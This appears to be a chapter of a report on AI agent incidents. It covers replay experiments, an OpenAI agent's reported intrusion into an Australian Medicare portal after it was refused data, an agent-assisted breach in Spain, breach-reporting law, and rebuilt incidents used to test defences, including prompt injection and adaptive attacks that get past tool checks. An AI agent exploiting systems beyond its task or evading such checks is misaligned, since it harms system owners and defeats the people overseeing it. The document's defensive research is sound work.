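In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a complete e-mail. With its original message, it succeeded in one of five reruns. Seven models supplied a corrected e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in all five, so they scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent had succeeded in three of five reruns with the original refund but failed all five with the changed one, so this model scored −60. A single rerun from that step with nothing changed would probably have succeeded, so an investigator who reran it only once might have credited a fix that did nothing.

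Grok 4.7 had the highest average, at +51.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the results don't establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model could repair.

In the comparison condition, the researchers restarted runs at a random step with the agent's own action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. This happened even though they had chosen stubborn failures, which succeeded only 3.5% of the time on average when restarted at the first irreversible action. The comparison was important because counting every successful rerun in a method's favor would have made the method look useful even if it diagnosed nothing.

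Explaining a failure can also be easier than preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it knew a run had failed, but +30.6 on the same runs when it watched them step by step and could intervene once. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference between the two. A company choosing a model to monitor its agents should therefore test it on live monitoring rather than on its analysis of past incidents.

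These were ordinary mistakes in a simulated shop, and Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can succeed without identifying the original cause. Real breaches are harder to replay because they involve live data and other organizations' servers. Even a simulated environment can be restored incorrectly without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined the failures. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. The final results had been identical even before this fix, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the error.

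Investigators seldom need to replay an incident to find the cause that is easiest to remove. If that cause is an excessive permission, a quick test with a login that has fewer permissions will confirm it. They do need replay to test claims about why the model made its decision, such as Yue's apparently untested claim that compaction made her agent start deleting e-mails.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

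In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It was researching medical spending, a task that involved no hacking, unlike that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then turned to the portal.

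OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or passwords. A company spokesperson described the incident more mildly in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, saying the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

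| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the prime minister's account) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the event after reviewing old evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check, about 35 hours after it arrived |
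| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal, and at least another 29 to report it. The government's own systems did not detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would examine why. Australia's signals intelligence agency is helping with the forensic work, but only OpenAI has the agent's prompts and tool calls. Services Australia can examine what reached its server, but it needs OpenAI's help to reconstruct the agent's decision.

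Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" describes its behaviour but doesn't explain it. The conditions that made the behaviour harmful are clearer. A public page let strangers run commands on the server, and the agent's environment let it send those commands to a real government site. Removing either condition would have stopped the intrusion. The government has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform, which would remove the first condition for this portal but not for other old sites with similar flaws.

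Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. The known facts support that description of the harm, but anyone who found the flaw could have used it, including people who would not have reported it.

### An agent as an intruder's tool in Spain

On 14 September, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, described the first notification it had received of a personal data breach allegedly carried out with an AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the agent scanned files for weaknesses, logged in, and searched the application until it found a flaw. It then used the flaw to change personal data and open invoices.

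In this case, the intruder appears to have used the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* quotes the agency describing the agent as "an instrument" for linking the stages of the attack. The breached company may not have used any AI, and it needed the same defences as against any other intruder.

The evidence is still thin. The account comes from the affected organization's own notification, which the agency is reviewing. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* notes that the agency named neither the organization nor the model. Nobody has published the reason for attributing this attack to a well-known language model. A victim can see how fast requests arrive and how they change, but usually can't see the prompts behind them. Simon Phillips of the security firm CybaVerse argued that the attacker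 must have bypassed an advanced model's safeguards, but the attacker could also have used an openly available model with its safeguards removed.

The agency said that one notification doesn't establish a trend, and AEPD (2026) counted 4,494 breach notifications in the year to June 2026. Breaches that alter data are unusual, whoever is responsible. Of 477 notifications that the agency broke down by type in June, 418 involved confidentiality and only 20 involved integrity. An organization whose data has been altered has to compare its records with a trusted backup as well as find out what the intruder read.

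It may also have little time to respond. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* quotes the agency's warning that an agent with a stolen account or key can move between services before anyone notices. A response plan that waits for a morning meeting to approve revoking a token would be too slow.

### Who must be told, and how fast

The organization in Spain reported its breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Other breaches fall under different rules, and some fall under several at once. The table lists the main duties as of late 2026.

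| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organization responsible for the data | The data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; people without undue delay | Since May 2018 |
| HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations | The people affected and the health department; also local media if more than 500 residents of a state are affected | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery; the department gets smaller breaches in a yearly report | Since 2009 |
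| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | Since December 2023; smaller companies since June 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |

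An amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73's duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

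A supplier must tell its customers of a breach without undue delay under the GDPR, and within 60 days under HIPAA. A hospital that rents a chatbot may therefore learn of a breach long after the supplier does, unless their contract sets a shorter limit.

The deadlines also start at different moments. The GDPR's 72 hours start when a company becomes aware of a breach, so poor monitoring delays the deadline. HIPAA partly corrects for this by counting from the day an organization would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence. The securities rule counts from when the company decides that an incident is material, though it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

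AI systems can make these deadlines harder to meet. Serviceaide's review of its exposed database, for example, took about four months. The GDPR allows an organization to report what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later, which helps when someone must read through thousands of conversations. Under the AI Act, the duty to report depends partly on a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident, so a provider doesn't need to complete a replay study first.

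### What the duties miss

Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak. If so, none of the four duties in the table would have required a report on it. For the same reason, the duties don't cover most demonstrated flaws, or near misses such as an agent trying to delete a live database and failing only because a backup job has locked it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has occurred, and that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses of the kind other high-risk fields have.

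Laws differ in which accidents they cover. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss and destruction of personal data, so it could apply to a deletion like the one at Replit even though no attacker was involved. HIPAA's definition covers the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient data but doesn't list destruction. The AI Act covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, which might include a large leak of personal data, but the wording is ambiguous.

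The Medicare intrusion also seems to fall outside all four. OpenAI was the source of the intrusion rather than its victim, and no personal data is known to have leaked. California's law on frontier AI gives developers like OpenAI 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported such deception in the Medicare case.

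Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such intrusions. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the Australian government has accepted proposals to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and to create a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It plans to include these proposals in a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions.

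### The case for a shared incident body

A breach often leaves evidence in several organizations. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft, Salesforce and the customers each held different parts of the record. In the Medicare case, the developer knew about the intrusion for weeks before the portal's owner did. A shared body could combine these records, warn others who use the same product, and use one set of definitions. It could also collect reports of near misses, which would show which safeguards had worked. The public catalogues rarely record this. Sidhu and colleagues cite proposals from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to require reports of near misses as well as incidents.

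One objection is the added work for companies and for the body that receives the reports. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received about 246 notifications a month from July 2025 to February 2026, and about 632 a month from March to June. Its figures don't explain the increase. A regulator can investigate only a few of the notifications it receives. apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* reports that the agency referred only 11 of that year's cases for investigation. Adding every injection attempt that an assistant ignored would make the serious reports harder to find.

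Companies also have reason to fear that a report will be used against them in court, or that a leak from the shared body would give attackers a list of unrepaired flaws. A new body could also duplicate the work of privacy, health and financial regulators, so that a hospital, for example, would have to file an additional report while still dealing with a breach.

These objections are strong against a body that demands every detail of every event, but weaker against one that accepts short, confidential reports of near misses and fully investigates a small number of cases. Aviation already separates these functions. NASA collects voluntary reports from pilots, whom it has no power to punish, and a different agency investigates accidents. An AI body that investigates incidents would need the legal power to obtain prompts, tool calls and saved states from developers, and the technical means to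 replay them. Without that power, it would have been no better placed than Services Australia to find out why OpenAI's agent went through the portal's blocks.

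## Tests of whether controls would have prevented the breaches

Organizations rarely publish their near misses, so claims that a control would have prevented a breach need other evidence. The weakest evidence comes from matching controls to past cases without testing them. Surveys of breached firms are somewhat better because they record which controls the firms had. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that repeat an incident with and without its suspected cause.

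### Controls matched to cases on paper

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent runs in a sandbox, a separate program holds its credentials, and the agent can connect only to approved network addresses. The prompt also contains labels and rules that identify text the model should distrust. Maiti compared this design with eleven case studies from a two-week exercise in which researchers tried to misuse agents built on OpenClaw. In one case, an agent gave 124 e-mail records to someone who had no right to see them.

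Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven cases, but counts only nine as directly mitigated. One of the nine is a case in which agents helped each other solve a problem, and Maiti's table lists it as needing no defence, which leaves eight. Defence against two of these, an impostor who copied the owner's display name and instructions planted in a shared document, depends entirely on the labels and rules in the prompt, which Maiti calls the most brittle part of the design.

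Nobody repeated the attacks against the new design, so the table contains predictions. The company was still moving to the design when Maiti wrote, and the agents' existing machines had no sandboxes, credential holders or lists of approved addresses. Some of the predictions are probably right, but the planned list of approved addresses for one group of agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram, and an agent could send a patient's record through either. When the company audited its machines, it found 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file and removed them the same day. This shows that an audit can find exposed credentials, but not how many breaches it prevents.

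*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar judgement more systematically, to about 95 failed agent runs. Independent review of the evidence that the agent had ignored would have applied to 74% of the failures, a task contract that fixed the agent's scope in advance to 67%, and rules enforced while the agent worked to 32%. Researchers can use these figures to decide which control to test first. But a reviewer's objection would not stop a failure if the agent or its owner ignored it.

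Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used a language model to extract what organizations did in response. About 6,900 of the articles mentioned a response, and the researchers sorted these responses into 32 types. One type is denying responsibility, and in an example about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the first "mitigation action" listed is an apology. The data doesn't record whether the same problem came back, so the study shows what organizations did after incidents but not whether it worked.

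### What IBM's 92% can show

Surveys at least record which controls firms had in place. IBM found that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. That finding has no comparison group, but IBM also found that only 40% of all 602 organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison.

Suppose the study had covered 100 organizations, and 20 of them had an AI-related breach. Of those 20, 8% (1.6 organizations) had proper access controls and 92% (18.4) did not. Across the whole group, 40 used access controls and 60 did not. The breach rates would then be:

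with access controls: 1.6 ÷ 40 = 4%

without access controls: 18.4 ÷ 60 = 31%

The calculation doesn't estimate the effect of access controls, although at face value it implies that they prevent almost nine-tenths of AI-related breaches. IBM's report also suggests that the relationship is causal, since Security Management quotes it as linking the low use of controls to "incidents driven by basic enforcement gaps".

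Every organization in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the two rates are shares of breached firms, not the risk that a firm faces. The rates can therefore differ even if access controls have no effect. Suppose that 2% of firms have an AI-related breach each year whether or not they use access controls. Firms with controls tend to be larger, in this example, and 18% of them suffer some other breach, compared with 8% of the rest. Among breached firms, the AI-related share would be 10% for those with controls (2 in 20) and 20% for those without (2 in 10). The controls would appear to halve the risk even though they had no effect on it. If firms with controls had fewer other breaches, the comparison would understate any benefit.

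The word "proper" is also a problem because firms described their own controls after the breach. Suppose that 40% of the roughly 120 firms with an AI-related breach had access controls, the same share as in the rest of the sample. Then 48 firms had controls and 72 had none. If 38 of the 48 decided in hindsight that their controls had not been proper, 110 of the 120 firms, or 92%, would report lacking proper controls. The other question was only whether firms used controls at all, so a firm with weak controls could count as having them in one answer and lacking them in the other.

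A firm that limits access to its models probably also installs security patches sooner and trains its staff better, and any of these habits might have prevented a breach. On the other hand, some firms without controls may have had no AI models to protect, which would make going without controls look safer than it is.

The 4% figure is also based on only about ten firms. ComplexDiscovery notes that the researchers chose the sample by judgement, that they did not test whether firms that declined to take part were different, and that their method can't establish causes. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of the organizations in its sample had an AI-related breach, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls. A year later, more of the affected firms had proper controls, yet AI-related breaches were more common. Growth in the use of AI could easily explain that, so neither year's figures measure how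 well access controls work.

### What insurers could compare

The evidence for basic controls in ordinary cybersecurity can be better than this, though IBM's figures on them have many of the same weaknesses. ComplexDiscovery reports that, in the 2026 study, identity and access management was associated with breach costs about $226,000 lower, and encryption with costs about $213,000 lower. These figures also measure the cost of a breach, not whether either control prevents one.

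Cyber insurers can make a better comparison. An insurer usually asks applicants which controls they use, such as multifactor authentication and backups, and later learns which customers make a claim. Applicants answer before any breach, so hindsight can't affect their answers, and the customers who never claim are the comparison group that IBM's survey lacks.

Claims data still can't separate the effect of a control from the effects of a careful firm's other habits. Applicants may also overstate their security to get a lower premium, and firms may not file claims for small losses. If an insurer refuses customers without multifactor authentication, it will have few such customers to compare with those that use it.

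To study AI systems this way, insurers would have to ask about them separately, because a company may require two-factor authentication for its staff but no authentication for its AI agents. They would also have to record whether each claim involved an AI system. For now, their findings about ordinary controls partly apply to AI systems, because many AI breaches have had ordinary causes.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a cause

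Wang and colleagues tested causes directly by rebuilding incidents from their ROGUE-AI catalogue as experiments. Each rebuild has a version with the hazard, which is the condition that the original report blames, and a comparison condition that lacks only the hazard. Agents do the same task in both. The effect of the hazard on a given model is:

τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

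P is the probability that a session ends in harm. If an agent causes harm in half of the sessions with the hazard and none of the sessions without it, τ is 50 percentage points. Because the researchers choose which sessions include the hazard, differences between careful and careless organizations can't explain the result, as they could in a survey.

In the reconstruction of the Replit deletion, the agent works offline on a demonstration application. It is told that a code freeze is in effect and that a search for executives is broken. According to the project's notes, the tests use the same database as the live site, and the test program begins by recreating the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore erases 1,206 live records. Across five models, the agents erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none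 of the 15 comparison sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

This is strong evidence that ordinary work can delete data when a database is shared. It is weaker evidence about what the agent did in July 2025, because SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands itself, while in the rebuild the deletion is a side effect of testing. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, erased nothing in 66 sessions.

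Language models largely built the experiments, and a model from a different vendor reviewed each one. Ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred by examining the files, database rows, payments and sent messages that a session left behind. The researchers first ran scripted agents. A reckless agent had to cause harm when the hazard was present but not when it was absent, and a careful agent had to cause no harm in either case.

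### What the rebuilt incidents showed

The team made 108 replications of 96 incidents and usually ran each of the five models three times in every condition. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in one of 549 without it.

The difference was statistically significant in 32 of the 108 replications. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to be sure of the cause, two had no usable comparison, and in the other 51 none of the five models caused harm. Wang and colleagues count 89% of the replications as successful, but they include 39 of those 51. In 23 of the 39, older or weaker models caused the harm, and the other 16 worked only after changes such as giving the agent more turns. With current models and the original rebuilds, the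 figure is 53%.

The table gives the lowest and highest harm rate among the five models for each root cause. A replication with two root causes appears in both rows.

| Root cause | Replications | Harm with the hazard | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | 13 | 49–73% | 0% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% | 0–3% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 21–45% | 0% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% | 0% |
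| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0–28% | 0–1% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0–30% | 0% |
| Fabrication | 4 | 0–20% | 0% |
| Failure escalation | 2 | 0–17% | 0% |
| Manipulation | 2 | 0% | 0–11% |

Untrusted components, such as a plug-in that its publisher has altered, caused the most harm with every model. When GPT-5.6-luna sent e-mail through a tool that secretly added a recipient, harm followed in all 30 repeated sessions. The model could have avoided this only by not sending the e-mail. A better model would therefore help little against a component like postmark-mcp, so protection has to come from checking the component itself.

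Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, did less harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions. Twelve of the replications copied published attacks such as EchoLeak, and these succeeded in only two of 180 sessions. But vendors have had time to prepare for public attacks, so a new one might succeed more often.

Differences between the rebuilt incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models for 2%. For these incidents, changing what surrounds the agent affects harm rates far more than switching between current models.

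### Which defences stopped the harm

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident's report or the vendor's fix. For some of these, they wrote an adaptive variant, which changes the form of the same harmful action to get past the defence. The table adds up the results for the five models. The defences ran on different sets of incidents, so the table doesn't strictly rank them.

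| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool use, such as lists of permitted actions, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

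Checks on tool use worked until an action changed form. One check stopped agents from opening pages a website had listed as off limits. When the researchers moved the data to a page that wasn't on the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it every time. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed them in an attachment. Both checks matched the text or form of an action. Narrow credentials are in the same row of the table but don't depend on an action's wording, so the 28% isn't evidence against them.

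Data-flow tracking, which restricts data according to its source, was much more effective. It also let GPT-5.6-luna finish its task in 18 of 27 sessions.

Requiring user confirmation prevented all harm, but the simulated user never got tired, whereas most of the real testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. GPT-5.6-luna finished far fewer tasks when it had to ask for confirmation. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks than they did without a defence, but the mix of tasks was different.

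One replication tested something close to pinning by hash. A tool's publisher changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software remembered the approval by the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it compared a hash of the description at every call. A hash of the description wouldn't catch a publisher who changed only the code behind it. Detecting that change requires a hash of the package as well.

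Rules written in the prompt were much less dependable. Wang and colleagues recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents on separate machines. Half of them couldn't finish their task because their key had gone to another agent. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for help on a shared message board when the settings listed one. None of the 70 agents posted when the settings listed a read-only file store instead. In a separate run, 39 of 50 agents messaged other agents despite a rule against it.

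### Specific warnings

The researchers also tested whether a warning could prevent mistakes. For each model, they took 7 to 11 replications it had usually failed and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the range of harm rates across the models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard only | 58–82% |
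| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| Existing rule repeated by the user | 67–80% |
| Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the full warning was that running the tests would erase the live database. The neutral note was just as long, so the improvement came from the warning's content, not the interruption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, causing harm in one of 40 sessions.

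Some models detected a hazard but still went ahead. The researchers replayed harmful sessions from the moment of the mistake. Even a warning immediately before the action made too little difference in 22 of 49 sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 of 49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Specific warnings also require someone to know about the hazard in advance. A company that knows its tests erase the live database would do better to give the tests a separate database than to warn about it. Warnings are more useful where the hazard can't be removed, such as when an administrator's agent has to work on a live server.

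### Where the experiments fall short

A replication of an incident can test only the cause its builders put into it, and for two well-known incidents that cause differs from the best account of what happened. In the replication of the Medicare intrusion, agents used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 sessions without the hazard. But according to OpenAI, the real agent got in through a public page and needed no login. The experiment is therefore good evidence about saved logins but little evidence about the real intrusion.

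The replication of the Lobstar Wilde transfer has a similar problem. The original agent's owner blamed the transfer on a lost record of the agent's balance, but the replication gives the agent a token amount in the wrong unit. GPT-5.6-luna never made the mistake in 60 repeated sessions, but those sessions didn't test how it would behave after losing its records.

With only three sessions per model, chance could also have affected the results considerably. If five models cause no harm in a total of 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%. The team repeated 15 of the replications 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. All the replications that had caused harm before did so again, and the others again caused none.

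Seven of the replications that produced harm are flawed because the comparison condition differed from the original in more than the hazard. Five of these seven are among the 32 with significant results. Another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, and only six of its versions matched the first ones on whether the incident would happen again.

The settings are also artificial. All the data was invented, and most agents ran in one simple program written by the researchers. The researchers repeated ten of the replications in two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All of that harm occurred in the replication of one incident, where the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. In the Replit replication, both products asked for permission and did no damage. The overall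 harm rates therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts for a particular product, but the difference between the two conditions is still evidence about causes.

### The earliest control for each case

The table lists the earliest stage at which a control would have stopped each case with a reasonably clear cause. "Tested" means somebody observed the same task or attack with and without the control. "Well supported" means the control's effect follows from how the software works, or a close equivalent passed a test. "Conjectural" means the effect depends on undisclosed facts, an imperfect filter, or steps nobody has tested.

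Monitoring doesn't appear because an earlier control was available in every case. It still matters to customers who can't change a supplier's design.

| Case | Earliest stage | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHire | Design | Permission check on each record | Well supported |
| Serviceaide; Sears Home Services | Design | Database that refuses connections without a password | Well supported |
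| Filevine | Design | Storage token that never leaves the server | Well supported |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Design | Login required at every endpoint by default | Well supported |
| EchoLeak; ForcedLeak; ShadowLeak | Design | Software that keeps private data from leaving once the model has read an outsider's text | Well supported: tracking stopped other injections, but no model repeated EchoLeak |
| Vincent AI; the business bank's assistant | Design | Model output displayed as plain text | Well supported |
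| Replit | Design | Separate database for development | Tested in a rebuild |
| DataTalks.Club | Design | Credentials that can't delete the live platform | Well supported |
| Lobstar Wilde | Design | Limit on each transfer, enforced by the wallet | Well supported |
| OpenClaw e-mails | Design | Read-only access to the mailbox | Well supported |
| Gym waiting list | Design | Permission check on each booking | Well supported |
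| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Design | No service shared between test machines | Conjectural: the rebuild covered only the first step |
| Medicare portal | Design | Tighter limits on the agent's web requests | Conjectural: its task required access to public sites |
| Hugging Face's handling of the uploaded dataset | Training | Isolated machine with no credentials for other systems | Conjectural: the intruder used more than one weakness |
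| Salesloft Drift | Deployment | Tokens that work only from approved addresses | Tested at one company, Okta |
| postmark-mcp; LiteLLM | Deployment | Packages pinned by hash | Well supported: a similar check stopped an altered tool |
| Anthropic's agents that reached three organizations | Deployment | Check that test machines have no internet connection | Well supported |
| Samsung | Deployment | Filter on text sent to the chatbot | Conjectural: filters often miss source code and meeting notes |
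| Community Bank | Deployment | Technical block on unapproved AI tools | Conjectural: the bank did not name the tool |
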